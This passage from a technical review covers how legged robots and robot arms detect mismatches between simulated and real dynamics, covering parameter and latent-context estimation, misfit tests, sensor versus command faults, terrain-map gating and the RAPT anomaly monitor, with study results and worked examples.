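Kumar and colleagues also compared several inputs to the policy in simulation. The physical conditions changed about once every hundred steps and ranged slightly beyond the training values. Each result is an average over three trained policies, with 1,000 runs per policy.

| Information about the physics given to the policy | Successful runs |
|---|---|
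| True latent context | 76.2% |
| Latent context estimated from motion | 73.5% |
| None, with domain randomization in training | 62.4% |
| The physical parameters themselves, estimated from motion | 56.5% |

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a policy given estimates of the physical parameters performed worse than one given no information about them. They explain that some parameters vary together and have the same effect on the robot's motion, so their values can't be determined separately from the data. The latent context doesn't have to separate these parameters, or even be correct, as long as it leads the policy to the right command.

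If a weak motor and a payload require the same commands, the encoder can give both the same code. This freedom helps control but limits diagnosis, because an operator would learn that something had changed but not what.

### Both kinds of estimate on a narrow beam

Ren, Zhu and Xiong (2026), in *LOAD*, combined the two forms. Their robot, a Unitree Go2, crosses narrow beams with an unknown load in a basket on its back. Two recurrent networks, which retain information between time steps, process the same proprioception. One learns from the true values in simulation and outputs ten numbers that encode how the torso's mass, centre of mass and inertia differ from those of the unloaded robot. The other learns only from reward and outputs a six-number latent context. In training, the basket held between 0 and 8 one-kilogram items.

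In the hardest test within that range, the simulated robot carried an 8-kilogram load on one side across a beam 8 centimetres wide. Without the latent context, it crossed in 41.7 percent of trials. Adding estimated inertia raised this to 62.0 percent, and adding true inertia instead raised it to 78.6 percent, so better estimates would have helped. With the latent context alone, the robot crossed in 91.7 percent of trials, and with the full system, which uses both the latent context and estimated inertia, it crossed in 95.3 percent. Each figure comes from 192 trials, so the difference between these last two could be due to chance. The difference was clearer at 10 kilograms, where the robot crossed in 69.8 percent of trials with the full system and 57.8 percent with the latent context alone. Over all 49 combinations of beam width and load, the full system succeeded in 96.5 percent of trials,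 and in 97.8 percent when it received the true inertia.

With 6 kilograms on one side, the network quickly and correctly estimated the sideways shift in the centre of mass, but its estimates of mass and inertia stayed too high throughout the crossing. An operator reading these estimates would have known which side the load was on but overestimated its weight.

On the real Go2, the full system carried up to 6 kilograms on one side across a 10-centimetre beam, while the version with only the latent context carried just the empty basket. Ren and colleagues report the largest successful loads for this test, but not success rates. They leave payload changes during walking to future work, so their results don't measure detection delay.

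### Locked joints, dead motors and the length of the history

An estimate of a named physical parameter is most useful when it identifies a part that someone can repair. In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) estimate the range of motion of each joint and the mass of the trunk. They chose explicit estimates for the real robot partly because people can inspect them. In their examples of sudden changes, the estimates settle within about 0.4 seconds.

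A Go2 was tested with changes that were present from the start of each trial. The motor controller imitated a damaged leg by resisting movement outside a narrow range.

| Change | Successes with online estimates | Successes without |
|---|---|---|
| Front-right leg limited to 30 percent of its range | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Front-right leg limited to 10 percent of its range | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2.5 kg payload | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
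| 5 kg payload | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The estimates helped, but even with them the robot failed half the time with the heavier payload. Li and colleagues report no false alarm rate, so we don't know how often the estimator would have reported a locked joint on a healthy robot. The estimator also can't detect a restricted joint until the joint reaches its restriction, because it moves normally up to that point, and a leg that takes small steps may never reach it.

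A longer history makes estimates more accurate, up to a point. In Li and colleagues' validation data, the error was lowest with a window of about 50 steps, or one second. They used 20 steps because that was nearly as accurate and required less computation.

Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, found that a much shorter history was enough to handle a motor that loses power. They trained policies for the Kyon, a 68-kilogram quadruped, with histories of 1, 2, 3, 5 or 7 observations, taken 50 times per second. Most of the improvement came from adding the second observation. They use three, which span 40 milliseconds.

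The type of fault probably explains part of the difference. A joint without power stops following its target, and the Kyon's observations include each joint's distance from its target. They don't include joint speed, but a second observation supplies it. The effect of a payload appears more gradually, in how the trunk moves over part of a stride.

Gravina and colleagues measured the reward and the similarity between the estimated latent context and the one computed from true simulator data, so the 40 milliseconds is not a detection delay. The simulator data includes which joints are healthy, but also body velocity, motor torques and foot contacts, so an estimate could match the true context closely and still represent the fault imprecisely. A separate output trained to predict which joints are healthy would provide an alarm that identifies the faulty joint, and its errors would be easy to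 count.

### Values outside the training range

A network trained to minimize squared error outputs roughly the average of the parameter values that produced similar motions in training. If those values were all between 0 and 8 kilograms, their average is too. The network was not trained to output the correct value for a 12-kilogram load or to indicate that the load is outside its range, so it may output 8, 6, or some other value.

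Ren and colleagues tested their estimator on 1,024 simulated loads. For loads of 9 to 12 kilograms, which were outside the training range, the errors in mass, inertia and the height of the centre of mass were larger than for loads within it. Only the estimate of the centre of mass's horizontal position remained accurate.

Better estimates alone would not have prevented the decline in performance at 10 to 12 kilograms. The policy that received the true inertia, without a latent context, also performed worse at these loads because it had never trained with them. After Ren and colleagues converted the full system to use a depth camera, it crossed with 12 kilograms in fewer than half of the trials at every beam width. The estimate and the policy therefore both become unreliable at these loads, where an operator most needs a warning.

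An engineer can train the estimator on a wider range of parameters than the policy. If the estimator is trained on loads of up to 16 kilograms and the policy only on loads of up to 8, an estimate of 11 kilograms indicates that the load is outside the policy's training range. An estimate that stays at the edge of the estimator's range should also trigger an alarm.

An estimator based on a physical formula can extrapolate better. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) describes one that infers a robot arm's gain (how far it moves for a given command) and delay from a probing motion. The gain error was 3.2 percent within the training range and 4.4 percent with an added load of 30 newtons. The delay estimate was exact for all 360 test probes, a third of which lay outside the training range. This approach works as long as the formula still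 describes the robot. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, note that a change outside the assumed family of models leaves a bias that more data cannot remove.

### Several explanations for the same motion

Suppose a push of 10 newtons accelerates a cart by 2 metres per second squared while it moves at 1 metre per second. A mass of 4 kilograms with a damping of 2 newton-seconds per metre fits this measurement, since $4\times2+2\times1=10$, but so does a mass of 3 kilograms with a damping of 4. More data cannot distinguish these two pairs if the acceleration always stays in the same proportion to the speed. Measuring the push as the cart starts from rest can distinguish them, because there is no damping force at zero speed and the same acceleration takes 8 newtons for the heavier cart and 6 for the lighter one.

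Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, derive how an error in one parameter leaks into another. They take a system whose position changes in each step by $bF_t - c\,v_t$ plus noise, where $F_t$ is the force, $v_t$ the speed, $c$ the damping, and $b$ a responsiveness that is larger for a lighter object. If the damping estimate is off by $\Delta c$, the least-squares estimate of $b$ is off on average by

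$$\Delta b = \Delta c \cdot \frac{\sum_t F_t v_t}{\sum_t F_t^2}$$

The fraction is large when force and speed rise and fall together, and zero when they are uncorrelated. More vigorous motion provides more information in total but does not necessarily reduce the fraction. Shin and colleagues therefore search for motions in which each parameter has an effect that changes in the others cannot reproduce. In simulation, this reduced the parameter error by 39.6 percent on average compared with the best earlier method for choosing motions.

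Some parameters cannot be estimated separately, however the robot moves. *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* (2026) notes that only certain linear combinations of an arm's masses, centres of mass and inertias affect its motion, and that the arm's geometry determines which. A network that outputs each of these parameters separately has to fill in what the motion does not determine with averages from its training data, and its output will look equally precise for all of them.

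As with parameters fitted before deployment, a change in the estimates is better evidence of a gap than their exact values. Attributing the change to the wrong parameter causes problems when someone acts on it, for example by looking for a payload that isn't there.

### Adaptation that hides the change

When a policy adapts well, the robot appears to move normally even though physical conditions have changed. In the oil-patch trial, the gait regained its rhythm although the floor was still just as slippery. A forward model that receives the estimate also adapts, so its residual shrinks, as it did for the crane in an earlier section. Logging the estimate keeps a record of the change after it stops being visible in the robot's motion.

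Bao and colleagues note that adaptive controllers often smooth the latent context and reset it when the prediction residual, or the change in the context from one update to the next, exceeds a threshold. Logging these resets provides something close to an alarm without computing anything new. But a threshold on the change between updates misses slow drift. If a warming motor moves the context by 0.001 per update and the threshold is 0.1, then at ten updates per second the context moves 0.6 in a minute without causing a reset. Comparing the current context with its value in healthy runs detects this drift.

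Bao and colleagues add that a policy that keeps adapting is hard to verify because its behavior changes. An alarm threshold set on last month's runs may no longer suit a policy whose weights have changed since then. The problem is smaller with Rapid Motor Adaptation, since the weights are fixed and only the eight numbers change.

### Testing whether the best fit is good enough

An estimator always outputs some value, even when no value explains the motion. This failure can be detected by putting the estimate back into a model, predicting the motion again and checking how much error remains.

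Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv (2026), in *Adaptive-MHE*, describe a controller that already does most of this. A Unitree Go1 pushes a box, and a program running alongside the controller repeatedly replays the latest stretch of motion in simulation with many candidate values of mass, inertia and friction. It keeps the values that minimize

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\big\|x^{\text{real}}_{k+1}-x^{\text{sim}}_{k+1}(p)\big\|^2_{W_x}+\big\|p-\hat p^{-}\big\|^2_{W_p}$$

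where $p$ is a candidate, $\hat p^{-}$ the previous estimate, and $W_x$ and $W_p$ set the weights. The second term keeps the estimate from jumping about, at the price of a slower response to real changes.

When the simulated box's mass changed from 4 to 6 kilograms during a run, the estimate soon converged on the new value. When the floor's friction coefficient rose from 0.4 to 0.8, the friction estimate took a few seconds to approach the new value. The mass estimate also moved briefly, although the mass had not changed, because the program attributed part of the friction to mass. In 15 simulated runs with a change of friction, the robot reached the goal 13 times with online estimates and twice with a fixed estimate made beforehand. The online version also worked on the real Go1 when a kilogram was added to a basket in mid-push.

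Keshavarz and colleagues use only the parameter estimate. For a detector, the value of the first sum at the best fit is just as informative, because it measures what the chosen parameters do not explain. The detector should leave out the second term, which measures only how far the estimate has moved.

A small invented example shows how the test works. An arm slowly raises its half-metre forearm, and a monitor records how much more torque the elbow needs than it would without a load. It takes readings at three positions: hanging straight down, 30 degrees from vertical, and level. The only explanation available to the monitor is a payload of 0 to 2 kilograms in the hand. One kilogram adds 0, 2.45 and 4.9 newton-metres at the three positions. The sensor noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.2$ newton-metres, and the misfit is

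$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\frac{(\tau_i-\hat\tau_i)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\tau_i$ is the measured extra torque and $\hat\tau_i$ the predicted one.

| True cause | Extra torque (N·m) | Misfit assuming no payload | Best-fitting payload | Misfit at the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg payload | 0.1, 2.3, 5.0 | 758 | 1.0 kg | 1 |
| 3 kg payload | 0.1, 7.2, 14.8 | 6,772 | 2.0 kg | 754 |
| Binding gearbox, 3 N·m of friction | 3.1, 2.9, 3.1 | 691 | 0.7 kg | 277 |

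If the explanation were right, the last column would exceed 6 in only 5 percent of tests, assuming one fitted parameter and independent, normally distributed noise. The value for the 1-kilogram payload is below 6, and the other two are far above it.

In the gearbox case, the estimate alone would mislead an operator. A payload of 0.7 kilograms is ordinary and well within the range, so the operator would have no reason to doubt it. The residual from the unloaded model would not reliably distinguish the gearbox case from a real payload either, since the values are close, at 691 and 758 respectively. Only the misfit that remains after fitting distinguishes them.

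The test depends on varied motion. If the monitor had only the reading at the level position, a payload of 0.63 kilograms would account for the gearbox's 3.1 newton-metres with zero misfit.

The result also depends on which parameters the monitor can fit. If it can fit a constant friction torque as well as a payload, the best fit for the binding gearbox is 3.0 newton-metres of friction and no payload, with a misfit of 0.7. This diagnosis is correct, but the test of fit no longer raises an alarm. A monitor therefore needs a limit on each estimate as well as on the misfit. Fitting more parameters lets it describe more faults, but also makes it more likely that some wrong combination will match the data from a fault it can't describe. Checking the fit on the next stretch of motion, which wasn't used for fitting, exposes some of these wrong combinations.

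The misfit also rises briefly after any sudden change, because no single set of parameter values fits data from both before and after it. If the misfit then falls as an estimate settles at a new value, the model can describe the change. If it stays high, the cause is either something the model leaves out or a parameter value outside the range the model allows. The misfit threshold should be set from whole nominal runs, as for any other score.

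A latent context can be tested the same way only if a model predicts motion from it. Rapid Motor Adaptation passes the latent context only to the policy, so there is no prediction to check. Dai and colleagues train such a model for a two-legged robot. One network infers a latent description of the dynamics from recent states and commands, and another uses it to predict the next states. They use the predictor to retrain the policy for new conditions, but the predictor's remaining error could also serve as a test of fit.

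## Separating sensor faults, command errors and changed dynamics

The elbow test distinguished a payload from a binding gearbox, but that result depends on the sensors being right and the motor having received the logged command. If an encoder slips on its shaft or a software update reverses the sign of a command, the residual may grow just as it does when the physics changes.

The cause of a deviation matters because the remedies differ. A slipped encoder needs recalibration, a reversed sign needs a software correction, and a payload inside the training range may need no response. The wrong remedy can do lasting harm. If engineers retrain a policy on data from a robot with a loose camera mount, the policy learns to aim slightly to one side and will miss once somebody tightens the mount. For this reason, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, warns against retraining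 after every deviation.

The survey also describes a robot finger that stops moving. An object may be in the way, the motor may have overheated or reached its current limit, or the finger may have lost communication. Camera images, motor currents, temperatures and command records can distinguish these causes, but only if they were recorded during the failed movement. For example, an image taken after the hand has withdrawn would not show any contact with an object.

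### How three errors enter one residual

Suppose that the robot executes a command $a'$ instead of the logged command $a$, and that its sensors add an error $b$ to the true state $s$. For small errors, the residual of a forward model $\hat f$ is then approximately

$$e_t \approx \underbrace{f(s_t,a'_t)-\hat f(s_t,a'_t)}_{\text{changed dynamics}} \;+\; \underbrace{B\,(a'_t-a_t)}_{\text{command error}} \;+\; \underbrace{b_{t+1}-A\,b_t}_{\text{sensor error}}$$

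where $f$ is the robot's true response, and $A$ and $B$ describe how much the prediction changes with the state and with the command. A monitor computes only the sum. If the command is a torque, half a newton-metre lost to friction and half a newton-metre removed by faulty software leave the same residual.

A constant offset in a joint-angle reading almost cancels out of the sensor term. The next angle is the current one plus a small movement, so $A$ is close to 1, and the offset shifts the readings before and after the step by the same amount. The residual therefore jumps in the step when the offset appears, then returns nearly to normal even though the encoder is still wrong.

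### A load and a false reading

Feedback control makes the offset harder still to see. Take a joint that turns about a vertical axis, so that gravity does not load it. A spring-like controller with a stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian holds it at a target of 0.50 radians. At rest, the motor torque balances the load:

$$50\,(0.50 - y) = \tau_{\text{load}}$$

where $y$ is the encoder reading. If a taut cable pulls on the joint with 2.5 newton-metres that the model does not include, the reading settles at 0.45 radians, and the log shows a tracking error of 0.05.

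Now suppose the cable is removed and the encoder reads 0.05 radians too high. The controller receives only this reading, so it moves the joint until the reading is 0.50 radians, which puts the true angle at 0.45 radians.

| Condition | True angle (rad) | Encoder reading (rad) | Tracking error in the log (rad) | Motor torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Load of 2.5 N·m | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
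| Encoder reads 0.05 rad too high | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.5 |

The load and the encoder fault each leave the joint in the same wrong position, but only the load's effect appears in the log. When both are present, the log is the same as with the load alone, although the joint is twice as far from its target.

Some controllers keep adding torque for as long as any tracking error remains. With such a controller, the load would leave no tracking error either, but the motor would still have to supply 2.5 newton-metres, which would be visible in its current. The encoder offset doesn't affect the motor current on this joint. On a joint that carries weight, gravity makes the offset slightly detectable in the torque. With the one-kilogram tool on a half-metre forearm, an error of 0.05 radians changes the expected torque by at most 0.25 newton-metres, which friction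 can easily hide.

### Checking one sensor against another

The main way to detect sensing mismatch is therefore to measure the same quantity with a second sensor and compare the readings. In the example, an external camera would put the joint at 0.45 radians in both faulty cases. The encoder reading would match the camera's under the load but differ from it by 0.05 radians with the encoder fault. This cross-check requires no model of the dynamics and no record of the commands, so a payload or a weak motor does not affect it.

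A four-legged robot can do something similar without a camera. If its shank is 0.2 metres long, an offset of 0.05 radians at the knee puts the computed foot position about a centimetre off. When the robot stands on a flat floor, that foot appears to be above or below the other three. A small stone under the foot would have the same effect, but only until the robot took a step.

A delay can make two accurate sensors disagree. If the joint turns at 2 radians per second and the camera image arrives 25 milliseconds late, the two readings differ by 0.05 radians. This difference changes sign when the joint reverses and disappears when it stops, whereas an offset does neither. *Physical AI* therefore recommends comparing sensor streams for matched states and measuring the end-to-end delay.

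Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the faulty one if its errors are independent of theirs. The survey points out that several estimates may agree and still be wrong because they share a faulty calibration. For example, if an engineer calibrated the camera by moving the arm to known encoder angles, the camera's estimates will include any encoder offset present at the time.

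### A terrain map weighed against the legs

*Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a prominent early system that resolves such disagreements while the robot walks. The robot, a four-legged ANYmal C, builds a height map of the ground from laser scanners or depth cameras. Its policy receives proprioception and 52 heights around each foot. The map lets the robot lift its feet before it reaches a step, but tall grass can appear in the map as a solid obstacle, and reflections can appear as trenches.

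A learned gate controls how much of the map reaches the policy. With $o^p_t$ for proprioception, $l^e_t$ for a 96-number summary of the map and $h_t$ for the network's memory, the system computes

$$b'_t,\,h_{t+1} = \mathrm{RNN}(o^p_t,\,l^e_t,\,h_t)$$

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\big(g_a(b'_t)\big), \qquad b_t = g_b(b'_t) + l^e_t \odot \alpha_t$$

The recurrent network (RNN) combines both kinds of sensing into a provisional estimate $b'_t$. The network $g_a$ and the function $\sigma$ turn this estimate into 96 gate values between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means each number in the map summary is multiplied by its own gate value. A value near 0 blocks that part of the summary, and a value near 1 lets it through. The policy acts on the result, $b_t$.

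The gate receives no labels for good and bad maps. In simulation, a teacher policy with perfect knowledge of the terrain provides the target commands. A student policy receives a corrupted map and learns to reproduce those commands and reconstruct the true terrain. The simulator adds ordinary noise to the map in most training episodes, large height offsets in 30 percent, and enough noise to make the map useless in 10 percent.

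Miki and colleagues then gave the real robot misleading maps and decoded its internal estimate of the terrain.

| Test | Terrain map | What the feet met | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam block | A solid step | A surface that gave way | The map cannot represent softness |
| Clear acrylic block | Roughly flat ground | A step | The sensors do not measure the clear surface accurately |
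| Covered sensors | Random values | Two stairs | No usable depth data |
| Slippery platform | Heights that shifted | A firm, slippery surface | Sliding feet upset the robot's estimate of its own position |

On the foam, the estimate first followed the map, then dropped when the foot sank in, and stayed corrected after the foot left the surface. With the sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair, revised its estimate and climbed. On the way down, it landed hard on its front feet but kept its balance.

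These disagreements have different causes. The sensors measured the top of the foam correctly, so replacing them would not help. On the slippery platform, the problem began with a change in the dynamics. Low friction made the robot's feet slide, which corrupted the map because the software locates the robot by assuming that its feet do not slide. A technician who saw only the unstable map might well have looked for a camera fault.

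### Whether the gate could serve as an alarm

Miki and colleagues did not test the gate as a sensor alarm, though it seems a natural candidate because it should close when the map becomes unreliable. Their evidence about the gate comes indirectly from comparing students with and without it. On ordinary simulated stairs with small map noise, the gate reduced the squared difference from the teacher's command from 0.96 to 0.85. With large noise, the two versions were nearly equal, at 1.44 and 1.39. They infer that the gate shuts out a noisy map, which is plausible, but the comparison provides neither a threshold nor a false alarm rate.

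The design also gives reasons for caution. The gate has 96 values, and no single value represents trust in the map as a whole. Map data also reach the policy through $b'_t$, so a closed gate does not fully exclude them. Training rewards gate values that help the policy, so the gate may close on level ground because an accurate map adds little there.

A more direct alarm would compare the height at which a foot meets the ground with the map's height at that point. An engineer can set the threshold, in centimetres, from nominal walks, which should include grass if the robot will walk on it. This alarm cannot warn of a bad map before the first contact. Miki and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty explicitly in future, so that a robot could probe doubtful ground with a foot. Their policy uses uncertainty only implicitly and acts as if hidden ground continues, so the robot may step off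 a narrow cliff.

Later systems reduce their reliance on vision in different ways. *VB-Com* (2025) switches a humanoid to a second policy without vision when poor perception disrupts its walking. *PROOF* (2026) also provides a fallback for degraded vision, while *CAP* (2026) blends sighted and blind walking continuously. Switching between two policies is easier to use for detection because a monitor can log and count each switch, whereas a continuous blend needs a threshold to define what counts as an event.

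Sensing the surroundings can also resolve ambiguity in proprioceptive signals. *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* (2026) trains a robot to retreat when the ground gives way, using proprioception alone. The average rate of false retreats was at most 10 percent on every type of terrain and was highest on downhill steps, the only terrain where false retreats outnumbered falls. Stepping down probably moves the feet and body in much the same way as a collapse. A terrain sensor could distinguish the two by detecting the step in advance.

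### Commands with the wrong meaning

A command can also be wrong while every sensor works. One program may send rotations in degrees to another that reads them as radians, or the two programs may order the axes differently. The values can all stay within their permitted limits, so a range check can miss the error.

In *Detecting Silent Action-Interface Mismatch with Calibrated Relational World Models*, Zhu, Li and Tang (2026) tested whether recorded motion can expose such errors. They used 432 recorded episodes from ten tasks in LIBERO, a public benchmark of simulated manipulation. Each command has seven numbers, for movement, rotation and the gripper. They altered the commands in five ways: halving all motion, swapping the X and Y axes, reversing X, shrinking rotations by the conversion factor between degrees and radians, and reversing the gripper command. They left the recorded outcomes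 unchanged, so the commands no longer matched the motion.

They compared three scores. The first is the error of a linear forward model. The second fits a mixture of four bell-shaped distributions to the state $s$, the command $a$ and the change of state $\Delta s$ together, and is high when the combination is improbable. The third uses the same mixture but asks only whether the change is probable given the state and command:

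$$-\log p(\Delta s \mid s,a) = -\log p(s,a,\Delta s) + \log p(s,a)$$

The added term removes the penalty for a state or command that is merely unusual. Here, recall is the share of altered transitions (single steps from one state to the next) that raised an alarm.

| Score | Recall at a 2.5 percent false positive rate | Alteration correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Linear forward error | 46.1% | 92.7% |
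| Probability of the whole combination | 61.0% | 95.8% |
| Probability of the change, given state and command | 65.7% | 94.6% |

The method identifies the alteration by undoing each of the five in turn and keeping the explanation with the lowest score, with "no alteration" as a sixth candidate. Suppose a command should move a gripper 2 centimetres along X, but the gripper moves 2 centimetres along Y. The prediction is off by 2.8 centimetres. Undoing a reversed X axis leaves the error at 2.8, undoing a halving doubles the command and raises the error to 4.5, and undoing a swap of the axes removes the error. A diagonal command of 2 centimetres along each axis would not have revealed the swap, because swapping the axes leaves that command unchanged.

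The false positive rate applies to single transitions. Recordings average about 122 transitions, so a rate of 2.5 percent means about three false alarms per healthy recording. However, a swapped axis usually stays swapped, so a monitor that pooled many transitions should catch more than these figures suggest. The thresholds for this comparison were chosen afterwards, from the clean test data, to give all three scores the same false positive rate. Thresholds set beforehand gave rates of 2.6 to 3.2 percent, with similar recall.

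Most smaller errors went undetected. With a fixed offset of 0.05 in the X command, the second score detected only 3.4 percent of altered transitions, although the method still picked the right explanation 73 percent of the time. The method also did poorly on delays of one or two frames. On recordings from HYDRA, another robot dataset, recall was between 10.6 and 12.1 percent. When the researchers removed the reversed X axis from the list of known faults, the method labelled 65 percent of reversed-X cases as swapped axes, which would lead an engineer to check the wrong line of code.

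The recorded motion also came from the correct command, and no robot executed an altered command. Median recall on the LIBERO tasks fell from 64 to 24 percent when a learned estimate of the robot's response replaced the recorded outcome. Zhu and colleagues call their method an offline diagnostic, state that "no alarm cannot certify a correct interface", and advise against using it to correct commands automatically. The method is a reasonable way to inspect logs after a software change. Munn and colleagues' humanoid monitor, by contrast, is meant to diagnose problems during deployment.

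A halved command is also hard to distinguish from a motor that produces half the commanded motion. The surest test is to log the command a second time, where the motor drive receives it. If the second record differs from the first, the fault is in the software. Reversed and swapped axes are easier to identify as command errors, since wear rarely makes a joint move backwards.

### A changed camera and a changed starting pose

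If different causes left residuals of different sizes, a monitor could separate them without extra sensors. An, Jia and colleagues (2026) provide a limited test of this in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*. Their model predicts a compact description of camera images and robot state 0.75 seconds ahead. In four simulated manipulation tasks, they either started the arm in an unfamiliar pose or moved the camera, then measured the prediction error during the last third of each episode.

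| Task | Changed starting pose | Changed camera view |
|---|---|---|
| Stove and moka pot | 5.17 | 5.72 |
| Mug in microwave | 4.17 | 4.59 |
| Two moka pots | 3.56 | 4.89 |
| Mug and pudding | 6.16 | 6.98 |

The changed camera gave errors 10 to 37 percent higher than the changed starting pose in every task. One likely reason is that the arm can move away from an unfamiliar starting pose as it works, while the camera remains in its new position. But errors varied more between tasks than between the two causes. The starting-pose error in the last task was higher than the camera error in the other three, so no single threshold could separate the causes across tasks. The comparison includes no unaltered runs. It also does not show how a payload or a weak motor would compare, because neither change affects the physics.

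An and colleagues measured these errors for another purpose, which was to correct later predictions. The correction reduced prediction error by 65 and 76 percent on two real tasks with unfamiliar starting poses. A monitor that used the corrected predictions could therefore miss a lasting mismatch, as happens with other adaptive models. The system stores an accumulated discrepancy $d$, which it updates as

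$$d_{t+1} = (1-l\,\delta t)\,d_t + \delta t\,\Delta_t$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the uncorrected error per second, $\delta t$ the time between updates and $l$ the strength of the correction. If the error stays constant, $d$ settles at $\Delta/l$. Logging $d$ would preserve the evidence that the correction removes from the predictions.

### From symptom to test

The size of a residual seldom identifies its cause, so the practical course is to run a test that would give different results for different causes. *Physical AI* illustrates this with a hypothetical fleet of robots that open office drawers. At one site, the robots approach and grasp the handle correctly, but the drawer sticks. A simulation rebuilt from the logs reproduces the approach, but its drawer opens easily. A camera or grasping error is therefore unlikely, and the problem is probably in the drawer itself. Pulling the drawer with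 a force-sensing gripper reveals a soft-close damper that the simulator lacked.

An engineer should check the sensor readings and logged commands before attributing the gap to physics, because replays and parameter estimates both use them as input. To distinguish physical causes that produce nearly the same motion, the survey recommends fast reversals to test the motors, controlled pushes to test friction and loaded lifts to test inertia. The table below extends the survey's list of symptoms and diagnostics with rows for loads, delays, command errors and terrain maps.

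| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| A joint stops short of its target and its motor works harder | Load or friction | Move the joint slowly both ways: the extra torque keeps its direction under a steady load and reverses with friction |
| Overshoot, sluggish tracking, unexpected slipping or jamming | Changed dynamics | Replay the same commands in simulation, including fast reversals |
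| Tracking looks perfect, but the tool or foot is in the wrong place | Encoder offset or camera calibration | Hold the robot still and compare with an independently calibrated sensor |
| Two sensors disagree only during motion, and the sign reverses with direction | Delay in one of them | Repeat at twice the speed: the disagreement should double |
| Motion along the wrong axis, in the wrong direction or at the wrong scale | Command error | Command one axis at a time and compare the command sent with the one the motor drive received |
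| Feet meet the ground at heights that differ from the map | Depth-sensor fault, soft ground or slipping feet | Stand still and rebuild the map, then probe the spot with a foot |
| Failures only with certain objects, layouts or starting poses | Conditions missing from training | Compare success rates condition by condition |

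## Do walking robots raise the alarm before they fall?

A walking robot that loses its balance hits the ground about a second later, so the alarm must come before then. Engineers can look for the cause of the mismatch after the robot has stopped. Some monitors check for the mismatch itself, while others check only for signs of a coming fall.

### RAPT, a mismatch monitor

Munn and colleagues report that a humanoid in their laboratory made a sudden, fast movement and nearly struck itself while carrying a load that its simulator had not modelled. They call such cases silent failures because the policy keeps issuing confident commands.

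The RAPT monitor receives about 140 proprioceptive readings from a Unitree G1 50 times per second. One network expands the readings into 256 numbers. A recurrent network combines these with its memory of earlier steps, and another layer reduces the result to 192 numbers. The last network uses these to compute an expected value and a spread for every reading. Each reading's anomaly score is its negative log-likelihood under this prediction. Training on simulated runs takes less than 15 minutes.

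The walking version is a forward model, meaning it predicts the next readings. The dancing and throwing versions instead reconstruct the current readings, which they receive as input. To keep the network from simply copying that input, Munn and colleagues add noise during training and limit how much information passes through the middle of the network. The trained network then reproduces combinations of joint angles and speeds that occur in healthy motion better than it reproduces others. But because reconstruction does not compare a command with its result, the dancing and throwing versions could miss a weak motor that still produces a plausible motion.

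The alarm sounds if any channel, or the average over all channels, exceeds its limit from calibration. An optional range check also raises an alarm when a reading leaves its calibration range by more than a set margin. The margin on each side is 5 percent of the range's width for tests in simulation and 20 percent for tests on the robot. If a knee moved between 0.2 and 1.2 radians during calibration, the check on the robot accepts anything from 0 to 1.4. It will detect a robot tipping over, but not a knee at 0.5 radians that should be at 1.0.

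### What the simulated score covers

In simulation, Munn and colleagues disturbed half of the robots in one of 15 ways and left the other half alone. With false alarms in 0.5 percent of nominal runs, the true positive rates given earlier average 0.72 over four tasks for RAPT and 0.38 for the LSTM-VAE, the best of four other detectors. Without the range check, the averages were 0.75 and 0.32. The check raises the LSTM-VAE's average but slightly lowers RAPT's, because it adds false alarms of its own.

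These averages are weaker evidence about detecting the dynamics gap than they seem. *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark*, the researchers' description of their public test data, lists 14 kinds of disturbance. Ten of them alter sensor readings or commands, for example by freezing a sensor or swapping two channels. Only four change the simulated physics or the robot's starting state. A detector could therefore do well on average and still be poor at noticing a slippery floor.

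The evaluation also picks the threshold after the test, setting it so that 0.5 percent of the nominal test runs raise an alarm. This is fair for comparing detectors, since all are treated the same way, but an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. With about 300 nominal runs of one dance, the threshold depended on just one or two in which the healthy robot nearly fell, which made the score unstable. The researchers added 544 runs to stabilize it.

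Training on less nominal data lowers the true positive rate at a strict threshold more than it lowers the AUROC. When the walking monitor trained on 1.5 hours of simulated walking instead of 6.2, its AUROC fell only from 0.911 to 0.891, but its true positive rate fell from 0.70 to 0.57. For one of the two dances, the true positive rate fell only from 0.63 to 0.61. Each figure comes from a single training run.

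Munn and colleagues trained 48 models, covering twelve combinations of seven design choices, to find out which choices mattered. For each setting of a choice, they averaged the true positive rate over all the models that used it.

| Design choice | True positive rate with it | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Score by the worst channel, not the average | 0.543 | 0.400 |
| Predict a spread for each reading, not only a value | 0.534 | 0.431 |
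| Use a memory of earlier steps | 0.520 | 0.435 |
| Compress the internal code lightly, not heavily | 0.530 | 0.452 |
| Predict the next reading, not the current one | 0.491 | 0.486 |

How the monitor combines its channels mattered more than anything in the network. The last row doesn't show that prediction worked better for walking and reconstruction worked better for the other tasks. The table covers only 12 of 128 possible combinations, too few to show how the choices interact, so it is a guide to what to try first, and the gains can't be assumed to add up.

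### Sixty-three anomalous runs on the robot

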